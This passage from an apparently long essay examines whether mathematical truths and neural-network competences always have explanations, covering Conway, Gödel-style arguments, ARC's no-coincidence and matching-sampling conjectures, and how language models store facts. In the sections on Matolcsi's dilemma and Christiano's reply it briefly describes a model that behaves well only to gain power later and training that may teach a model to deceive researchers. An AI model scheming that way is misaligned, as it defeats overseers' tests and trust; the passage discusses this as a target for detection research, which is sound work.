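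The bits of omega therefore contain a huge amount of information very compactly. No program much shorter than N bits can produce the first N of them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is about as high as it can be. No one can derive them from axioms that contain much less information than the bits do, either. Chaitin concludes that the only way to prove such facts is essentially to assume them.

Whether facts about the bits of omega are true for no reason depends on what counts as a reason. Chaitin follows Leibniz in thinking that a theory explains something only if it is simpler than what it explains. By that standard, he has a good case against the principle of sufficient reason. But each bit of omega does follow from facts about which programs stop, so it has a reason in a weaker sense, even though that reason is no simpler than what it explains.

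The bits of omega do not contradict the no-coincidence principle either. They look exactly like coin tosses, so there is no coincidence that needs a reason. There would be one if the first million bits were all 0. The value of omega also depends on the programming language, which makes its individual bits rather unnatural objects in Gowers's sense.

In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), the mathematician John Conway argued that truths beyond the reach of proof may be much closer to ordinary arithmetic than the highly contrived Omega. He considered a simple rule that multiplies even numbers by 3/2, and multiplies odd numbers by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 4, this gives 6, 9, 7, 5 and back to 4. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. The question is whether this second sequence ever returns to 8.

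Conway was sure it does not. After 200,000 steps, the numbers have more than 5,000 digits. If even and odd numbers are equally common, each step multiplies the number by √(3/2 × 3/4) on average, which is about 1.06, so the numbers should keep growing. He called this sort of conclusion "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious".

Conway also believed that nobody can prove the sequence never returns. It fails to return only because the odds against it are enormous, which leaves a tiny chance that it does. A proof would have to rule out that chance, and there seems to be nothing it could use to do so. Conway could not prove that no proof exists, and he suspected that this is impossible to prove too. He did have such a proof for a more complicated game, which uses a list of 24 fractions. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a starting number from which this game never reaches 1,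 but the axioms cannot settle whether it does.

The averages are not perfectly reliable. In the sequence starting from 82, Conway found a stretch of 227 steps over which the numbers should have grown about 500,000-fold but instead shrank by a factor of about 76,000. He admitted that this casts some doubt on his argument, though the sequences look much more regular over longer runs.

Conway came to suspect that the Collatz problem is also beyond proof. It asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The problem appears to be still open as of December 2026. If Conway was right about the number 8, there is a truth with a good reason but no proof. That would be awkward for anyone who thinks proofs are the only reasons in mathematics, but not for Gowers, because it would be an outrageous coincidence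 if the sequence did come back.

### A sentence that a checker cannot explain

Aaronson shows that the difficulty Kurt Gödel found for proofs in 1931 also arises for the hope that every mathematical truth has at least a convincing reason, which may fall short of proof.

Suppose a computer program, E, reads a statement and a proposed explanation of it, then accepts or rejects the explanation. Suppose also that E never accepts an explanation of a false statement. We can then write a second program, M, that goes through all possible texts one by one, submits each to E as an explanation of the statement "M never stops", and stops as soon as E accepts one. M can be written this way because a standard programming technique lets a program refer to its own code.

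If E ever accepted one of these texts, M would stop, and "M never stops" would be false. E would then have accepted an explanation of a false statement, which we assumed it never does. So E rejects every text and M runs forever, which means "M never stops" is true but E accepts no explanation of it. Aaronson's version applies the same reasoning to the sentence "E accepts no convincing explanation of this sentence."

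The argument rules out a single checker that accepts explanations only of true statements and accepts at least one explanation for every true statement of arithmetic. It does not identify a truth that has no explanation. The statement used against E depends on E, and we have just explained why that statement is true, namely that M never stops because E never accepts an explanation of a falsehood. Another checker could assume that E is reliable and accept this explanation, but it would accept no explanation for some other truth.

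One might try to avoid this problem by allowing explanations that can turn out to be wrong, as ARC does with its estimates. Aaronson describes an argument about this that he learned from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. Suppose P checks plausibility arguments, and we build a program from P as we built M from E. If P accepts an argument that this program never stops, the program stops, so P's acceptance makes the argument's conclusion false. This is strange but not contradictory, because plausible arguments sometimes have false conclusions. Aaronson thinks this rules out some properties one might want from such a checker, but that a weaker system might still be useful.

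This gives little reason to think a learned competence could lack an explanation. Omega, the number 8 and the program M all involve processes that may go on forever. A network running on a computer accepts only finitely many inputs of a given length, so anyone with enough time could find out how often it succeeds by running it on all of them. The result always has a proof, though the proof may be extremely long and explain nothing.

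### Proofs and reasons

Simon DeDeo discusses long proofs in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), a reply to Gowers. Suppose some even number with a thousand digits is not the sum of two primes. One could prove this by subtracting each smaller prime from it and showing that the result is never prime, but there are more than 10⁹⁹⁵ such primes. The list would be a reason of sorts, but DeDeo thinks mathematicians would not regard it as a good one. He suggests a weaker version of the no-coincidence principle, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably short proof.

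This version conflicts with a widely held assumption in the theory of computation that no proof system has short proofs of all logical truths, meaning formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. If the assumption is correct, a great many logical truths have only enormous proofs, and adding a few clever axioms does not get rid of them. DeDeo sees two ways to resolve the conflict. Either some truths have good reasons but no short proofs, or the no-coincidence principle is only a useful heuristic that sometimes fails.

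There are fairly clear examples of facts that have a good reason but no short proof. Consider a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no questions and 1,000 random constraints, each of which forbids one of the eight possible combinations of answers to three of the questions. A random set of answers satisfies each constraint with probability 7/8, and all of them with probability (7/8)^1,000, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are only about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so almost certainly none of them works. The excess of constraints explains why the puzzle has no solution, but it doesn't prove that there is none, because these particular constraints might happen to allow one. Many theorists suspect that large puzzles of this kind usually have no short proof that they are unsolvable.

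The Riemann hypothesis is now an example of the opposite situation, because it has a proof but no one understands why it is true. It is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The function is closely connected with the distribution of the primes. Gowers gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood had thought it false, and wrote in 1962 that there was "no imaginable reason why it should be true", according to a passage that a reader quoted under Aaronson's post.

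Two ways of stating the hypothesis help explain their disagreement. Trillions of points lying exactly on one line looks like an outrageous coincidence, so there should be a reason. But the hypothesis is also equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to a given size differs from the usual estimate by about as much as it would if the primes were random. Stated this way, the hypothesis is only that nothing strange happens, and its failure would need a reason. So even for a natural statement, it may not be obvious what the coincidence is.

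On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

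The lack of a simple proof may be temporary. Alpöge's announcement, which appears in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, includes a prediction that others will massively simplify the argument. If they reduce it to a few ideas, the no-coincidence principle will have another success. If the shortest proof still consists of millions of unrelated steps after decades of work, the Riemann hypothesis will be a serious candidate for a natural and striking truth that holds without a good reason.

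The proof is also a reason not to call anything permanently unexplained. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as the latest in six months of extraordinary results, including 706 that OpenAI released at once. The fact that human researchers have long failed at something is now weaker evidence that it cannot be done than it was when Conway wrote.

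### How good is the record?

If the demand for explanation rests on past success, a competence that nobody could explain would be a counterexample, but a single one would make the generalisation only a little less reliable. It would matter more if many researchers had tried hard to explain it with good tools and had succeeded with similar competences.

The track record of the no-coincidence principle is also hard to judge. DeDeo points out that mathematicians use the principle to decide what to work on. They avoid claims that seem to have no reason behind them, so they rarely find out whether such claims are true. The principle may look more successful than it is because mathematicians avoid the cases where it fails.

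Interpretability researchers face the same problem with much less experience. The best-known explanations of modular addition cover only a minority of the networks that learned it, and Lindsey and colleagues chose which prompts to trace. A fairer test would be to pick competences at random, before anyone knew which looked tractable, and record how many researchers could explain. Until someone does this, the long record of success in mathematics is an encouraging analogy for neural networks, but we cannot use it to estimate how often their competences have explanations.

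## The demand stated as a conjecture about computation

Gowers's no-coincidence principle is hard to test because nobody has defined exactly what counts as an outrageous coincidence or as a reason for one. Eric Neyman proposed a precise version for logic circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns a property so unlikely that we would not expect any large circuit to have it by chance. Neyman conjectures that for every circuit with the property, there is a short note about its structure that lets a fast program tell it apart from almost all random circuits.

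### An outrageous coincidence in a circuit

The circuits are reversible, which means that their output determines their input. A "not" gate is reversible, but an "and" gate isn't, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of input bits. A circuit made only of reversible gates shuffles the possible strings of bits, turning each into a string of the same length and no two into the same string.

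Neyman's circuits act on 3n bits. He suggests making a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate takes three of the bits and applies one of the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 5, so that the circuit acts on 15 bits. If the last five are zeros, the other ten are free, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs to consider. A random output ends in five zeros with probability 1/32, so we would expect about 32 of the 1,024 to do so. The chance that none does is about (1 − 1/32)^1,024, or roughly e^(−32), which is about one in 10¹⁴. In general:

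(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

This calculation treats the circuit as a random shuffle, which theorists believe is a good model of a deep random circuit. But some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The calculation is far off here, and anyone who looks at the circuit can see why.

Luck could explain a one in 10¹⁴ coincidence, since there are vastly more than 10¹⁴ circuits of this size and many of them must have P by chance. It becomes a worse explanation as n grows. With n = 20, Neyman's recipe can produce fewer than e^200,000 circuits, and the chance of P for each is about e^(−1,000,000), so luck would be a very poor explanation if any of them had P.

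### The verifier and its advice

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π (nothing to do with the number) such that:

- for every C that has P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V(C, π) = 1.

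"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square or cube. The number of relevant inputs grows exponentially, so the verifier does not have time to try them all, and the advice must make that unnecessary.

The advice explains why a circuit has P by making P unsurprising, and it need not prove that the circuit has P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases matter, and the chance that none of them produces an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept every such circuit that has P, and it may have no way to tell those from the rest. So "the first n bits are untouched" should be good enough advice, even though most circuits it describes lack P.

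Neyman arrived at P after simpler versions failed. He first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is no coincidence. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Random testing doesn't work for P when n is large, because in a typical circuit without P, only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ violates it.

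The direct evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC says it has generated small reversible circuits with P and that the structure responsible was immediately obvious. This may not hold for larger circuits. ARC had also proved a similar principle for networks of points and lines that contain far too many triangles, but concluded that this setting was too simple to be interesting.

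One reader objected that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, and that often the only explanation is that someone ran the computation and saw what happened. ARC replied that if it takes 10 bits to specify a computation, there are 1,024 such computations, and about ten of them will do something that has a 1% chance, so those ten need no explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much less likely than the number of candidates would lead us to expect. The reply is good, but it narrows the principle so that most facts about most computations fall outside it.

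### Why 99% and not all

A single input that ends in n zeros and produces an output ending in n zeros is enough to show that a circuit lacks P, while showing that it has P means ruling out every such input. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class where a "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP because an input of this kind is a certificate for "no".

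Deciding whether a reversible circuit has P is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary circuit D, which reads n bits and outputs one bit, ever outputs 1. We can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when D never outputs 1.

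If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the advice would be a short certificate for all claims of this kind, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists think, as ARC does, that NP does not equal coNP, and the same assumption counts against DeDeo's idea that every outrageous coincidence has a short proof. The verifier's task is much easier if it has to reject only 99% of random circuits, because it can reject typical ones without being able to judge every structured circuit correctly. For instance, it could start by setting aside any circuit with an odd mixture of gates as possibly structured.

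ARC admits that the 99% figure is a convenient choice, and that many theoretical computer scientists think even this version is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that works for 99% of the circuits without P could be turned into one that works for any share below 100%, though the resources it needs might grow exponentially. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

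Refuting the conjecture would be very hard, however. The conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so a refutation would prove that they differ. It would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field (here P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, not Neyman's property). A reader of Neyman's post added that anyone presenting a family of circuits as counterexamples would have to prove that they have Neyman's property, and the verifier could then accept that proof as advice. ARC answered that someone might still show indirectly that every verifier fails on some circuit.

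Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because nothing rules out a huge circuit having P by luck. Conway faced the same problem with the number 8. Neyman has made the principle precise, but it is still hard to test. The most likely way to make progress is to find a verifier that seems to work and let people try to defeat it.

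### Neural networks in place of circuits

Random reversible circuits have little in common with neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace these circuits. They needed randomly weighted networks that behave like random functions, so that knowing the output for one input would barely help predict the output for another.

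They found that this depends on the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input. In wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the function is nonlinear and averages zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel, but ReLU does not because it is never negative.

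This is because a function with a non-zero average pushes the activations of two unrelated inputs in the same direction, so they become correlated. With ReLU, the correlation is about 0.32 after one application, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats almost all inputs alike. If the average is zero, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and any initial correlation decays exponentially with depth. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, so the shifted function qualifies.

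Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property they treat as unlikely is that the outputs are never all negative when every input is 1 or −1. As written, this property does not seem unlikely. All n outputs are negative for about one input in 2ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so by Neyman's kind of estimate about 37% of random networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. Considering only half of the outputs would fix this, since the chance that a random network has the property would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

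The mathematics also has a gap, because the leftover dependence between outputs shrinks much more slowly for networks than for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true, but they say that rare behaviours tend to leave detectable structure if it is, and that inscrutable networks may be common if it is false.

### The matching sampling principle

Neyman's conjecture is about a yes-or-no property, but for trained networks we usually want a number, such as how often the network is right. ARC's second conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate a network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights.

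Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The mechanistic method has to do at least as well in roughly the time that N runs would take. To prevent the advice from containing the answer, ARC splits the network's input into two parts, a context and the rest. The method has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context, and there are far too many contexts for the advice to contain all the answers.

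Rare events show why this would be useful. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds in one run in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs to produce one alarm, whereas about three million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. But the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ fails without independence. If the three conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

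It is less obvious why analysis should match sampling when there is little structure to find. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. It might arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, a fact the advice could include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations give 1. There is no deeper reason for the 502, but given advice that only ten bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with far fewer runs than sampling would need.

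The principle therefore allows brute facts, provided they take little computation, which makes it more believable than a demand for a reason behind every detail.

The conjecture's weak point is that ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic". Random sampling already meets the requirements on time and error, so only the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic makes the conjecture about explanation. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a hundred runs of a network all output 1, and the only available argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known cases but still use 0 for the rest, until given a structural reason to expect more 1s.

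The principle is only that suitable advice exists. A stronger version is that ARC can also collect this advice during training, as it plans to, using roughly no more computation than the training itself. Only the stronger version would mean that explanations can be found in practice.

### What works for random weights

In May 2026, ARC researchers reported their best evidence so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. Given the weights of one randomly chosen network, the task is to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The paper's method does this without running the network on any input.

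Instead, it passes a summary of all possible inputs through the network. Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. If each input independently follows a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. After ReLU, the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. This calculation gives the exact average in a few operations, without thousands of sample runs.

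Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method tracks this with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order cumulants describe how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order would all be zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. At each layer, the method works out the effect of the weights on the cumulants with straightforward algebra, then approximates the effect of the activation function with polynomials. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the estimate.

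The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order, so the method drops those above a chosen order. In wide random networks, the dropped cumulants are usually tiny because different neurons are almost unrelated. But a neuron is strongly related to itself, and an approximation that ignores this has an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues predicted this problem from theory and corrected for it. When they removed the corrections, making the network wider no longer improved the estimates.

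Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

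The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers changed the last step of four-layer networks so that a neuron output 1 if its input exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They then compared their method with 5,695 sampling runs, which took a similar amount of computation. That many runs are almost useless for an event much rarer than one in 5,695, but the new method had an error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

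### Why trained networks are different

A network with random weights has no competence to explain, but the result shows that one can deduce what a network does when its weights have no special structure. This gives a baseline for noticing such structure when it is present. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each small change that training makes to the weights.

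Nobody has worked out this step yet. The method works because the high-order cumulants are too small to matter, but training can make particular ones large because they help the network do its task. There are far too many to track all of them, so the estimator would need advice about which to keep. This problem may already have appeared in a small experiment, where Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with sixteen. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

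In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Such networks are still far from those in AlgZoo, let alone language models. Even for random weights, matching sampling is an open problem when networks are very deep or narrow.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in August 2026, divides its plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

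Christiano supports the first bet by appealing to experience with computer experiments. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they favour one side of the table, or write a search program that should succeed 1% of the time and see it succeed 99% of the time. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough for their predictions to roughly match the results. He sees trained networks as more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

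The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have been able to explain by hand the patterns they discover by hand. Training discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find the explanations. This is a guess about how the difficulty of discovery and the difficulty of explanation grow, and there are not yet any examples from trained networks to measure either trend. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

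Neither bet implies that explanations will be much shorter than the network or that people will understand them. Christiano says in a comment that a successful explanation of a chess program would let a computer predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out, but it would not teach anyone chess.

### From mathematics to trained networks

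ARC is confident in the first bet because it holds that surprising mathematical facts have explanations. It is a surprising mathematical fact that a network with certain weights performs a well-defined task, so this fact should have an explanation too.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the premise. He wrote a series of posts, linked from ARC's blog, about the obstacles its research faces. He reports that he and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple argument for them, even where a proof was long or missing. For example, there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, because primes thin out slowly enough that such pairs should keep turning up by chance.

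The Hadamard conjecture was an exception. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of 4, a square grid of that size can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason, which Matolcsi considered an awkward foundation for a research programme. He still found the principle at least somewhat plausible, and one unexplained case is not much evidence against it.

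Matolcsi has more serious doubts about writing the explanations down. Mathematicians can write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, but no such language has ever existed for arguments like the one about pairs of primes. He thinks creating one would revolutionize mathematics. ARC's attempts had not got very far when he left, and he put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about zero.

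The matching sampling principle partly answers this. It replaces the question of whether an argument is convincing with whether an estimate is accurate, and the random-network result shows that progress on the latter is possible without a general language. But generality is needed again if the principle is to hold for every type of network. ARC notes that some network designs can imitate any computer program. An estimator for those would have to use any structure a program can have, which sounds nearly as ambitious as the language Matolcsi thought out of reach.

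Selection can satisfy the matching sampling principle without a mechanism, just as it can satisfy Gowers's principle. If someone generates a billion random networks and keeps the one that happens to do best on some task, there may be nothing inside that network that accounts for its success. ARC accepts this and would allow the advice to be just that the network was selected for its luck.

Impressive abilities probably do not often arise from this sort of luck, because each extra bit of it doubles the number of networks one has to try. No such search could find a network that translates French. Training gets much further by improving weights step by step, which lets it build up structure. Small amounts of luck could still remain in a trained network, for example in how its errors happen to cancel.

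### What would count as failure

Neyman wrote that if his conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. But a refutation would also settle some of the hardest problems in computer science, so ARC is more likely to learn whether networks are explainable by trying to explain actual ones.

Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that, if ARC's plan is going to fail, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027. He is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training. Mike Winer, another ARC researcher, writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

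These deadlines test the second bet much more than the first. If ARC gives up in 2027, the most likely reasons will be that its methods were too weak or needed too much computation. Evidence against the first bet might instead be a small network that performs a simple task far better than chance, but that can't be explained by methods that routinely explain other networks of the same size and kind. Nobody can look for such a case yet, because no method routinely explains trained networks by ARC's standard.

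## Learned facts that have no further explanation inside the model

The small networks that ARC studies perform tasks that mathematics defines completely. Language models also learn facts about the world, which nobody could work out from mathematics. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts its plan, gave an example in 2025. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that word usually came next in its training texts.

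Those texts contained the name so often because Obama won the 2008 election, which had economic and political causes, which had earlier causes. But GPT-2 does not contain this explanation, and even a model that had learned a lot of American history could not derive the surname from the first name. The pairing is therefore a brute fact only within the model, and it has no bearing on whether anything in the world lacks an explanation entirely.

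Only part of the model's behaviour is brute, even in this limited sense. The training texts alone explain why the model answers "Obama" and not some other name. But the model's parts and the steps it carries out may well explain how it recognises "Barack" and raises the score of "Obama".

### Matolcsi's dilemma

ARC hoped to explain every phenomenon that it might observe in a network. If "Obama" is an exception, ARC needs a rule for deciding what else is. A model that behaved well only as a strategy for gaining power later would pass every test where the prompt asks it to behave well. If the rule let ARC treat this behavior as one more regularity learned from the training data, with no further explanation needed, it would be useless, because this is the case that ARC most wants to detect.

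The alternative is to require an explanation for everything the model has learned. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Both facts follow from gravity, and by most standards deriving them from gravity is a better explanation than listing them separately. An automatic search for the best explanation might therefore rediscover Newton's physics, which played no part in the model's behaviour. This could take far more computation than training the model did, and the search might run out of time before it found anything related to deception.

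Explaining only how a model thinks, and exempting what it has learned about the world, doesn't help much. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate the two cleanly. He also expects a model's thinking to contain many regularities that the model itself could not explain, just as human psychology contains many that people can't explain.

One reader of Matolcsi's post replied that training already handles a similar problem. A model has no room to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so training favours a general rule. It has to memorise surnames, because no rule predicts them. A search for explanations could perhaps choose between rules and memorised facts in the same way, by imitating training. But training only has to find what improves performance, while the search also has to find why a model behaves well, even if a sincere model and a scheming one would perform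 equally well.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as regularities with no explanation. He agreed that this was frightening, because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why a model's honesty needs one.

ARC now distinguishes between computation and data. Christiano wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

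An explanation may take facts as given only if they are about data from outside the system. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. Analysing the chatbot can't reveal these frequencies, so someone has to count the requests. Winer considers counting safe here because nothing has optimised people's requests to mislead researchers, whereas training has optimised the model to look good and may have taught it to deceive.

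Christiano also prefers to take simple facts as given. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny share of a model's weights can represent it. The claim "this model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, because the claim refers to everything the model does. An explanation that took it as given would assume most of what it was supposed to explain.

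On this plan, ARC no longer has to decide in advance which details of a computation deserve an explanation. The advice it plans to collect during training would cover only the structure that training has built. The estimator would work out details without such structure only when a question requires them. "Explaining everything" thus means being able to estimate everything efficiently, which is a weaker goal than having an illuminating reason for every detail.

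### Trying the reply on examples

Suppose someone assigns one of four sports at random to each of 1,000 invented names, and a network memorises the list. Each assignment takes two bits to write down, so the whole table takes 2,000 bits. Christiano accepts that a random table has no shorter explanation. The table is data, so we can take it as given, but we still have to explain how well the network reproduces it. If the network gets 970 names right, we have to derive that number from the weights and the table. This seems to be the right division between what we can assume and what we have to derive. The derivation is also easy, because we can run the network on all 1,000 names without assuming anything about untested cases.

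Chess is a clearer example of computation than it may seem, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and had no training set. As Winer points out, a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. AlphaZero therefore can't have simply picked up the value of a queen from its data. A program that learned from human games would be a less clear example, since human moves are data, but what its weights do with a given position would still be computation.

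Nobody can do what Christiano asks in the case of chess. ARC cannot yet deduce the accuracy of a network with 432 weights, and a strong chess network has far more. In his reply, Christiano says what would count as success but gives no evidence that success is possible.

Google DeepMind uses English plurals as an example of what it calls memorisation with rules of thumb. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "child". The rule and the exceptions are both facts about English, so an explanation can take them as given. Whether a model uses the rule for a given noun is a fact about that model, which might have memorised "houses" separately even though the rule covers it.

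The simplest description of the data can therefore differ from the correct description of the model. The same is true of the apples and the Moon, where gravity is the simpler account of the world but the model stores two separate facts. An explainer that prefers simple facts could choose Newton's law of gravity over the two facts the model stores. Christiano proposes that ARC aim to learn roughly the facts that the model has learned, by learning whatever about the environment helps to predict the model's loss.

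This is a sensible aim, but ARC has not made it a focus so far. *Returning to ARC* lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. Christiano has a good answer to the worry that ARC would have to exempt good behaviour, but his answer to the worry about rediscovering Newton is still mostly a plan.

### Tracing a stored fact

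*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes two operations in a language model's layers of neurons. The layers first combine features, such as those for "Michael" and "Jordan", into a feature for the person. They then retrieve facts about that person, such as that he plays basketball. The first operation is easy to describe as a step in a mechanism, but the second has been much harder to explain.

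In 2023, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. By removing parts of the model, they narrowed the lookup down to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons. These layers take in the pieces of an athlete's name and produce activations from which a linear formula can calculate the sport. The team could not explain how the layers do this.

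The team then argued that this failure was to be expected. Some features, such as an edge in a picture, are shared by many examples and help with new ones. Others, such as being Michael Jordan, pick out only one example or a few. In pure memorisation, only the second kind helps. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. General concepts would therefore not help a network recall such memorised facts, so researchers should not expect to find them in its intermediate steps.

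One can still describe each neuron exactly, but the description is not very helpful. A neuron might activate at 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through the list. The team points out that this makes every neuron a lookup table, and the network's output a sum of lookup tables that training has adjusted to give the right answers. The team thinks this rules out the usual kind of circuit, in which every intermediate value stands for something people can recognise.

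A real athlete's name gives some clues to their sport, so this is not quite a pure case of memorization. The name may indicate where someone comes from, which makes some sports more likely, and the last part of a name alone predicts the sport better than chance. But the model did much better than the team expected from such clues alone.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms. When a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, for example, each mechanism contributes to the score of the right answer, and the contributions add up. The location of facts also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early layers of neurons play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen models rely more on attention.

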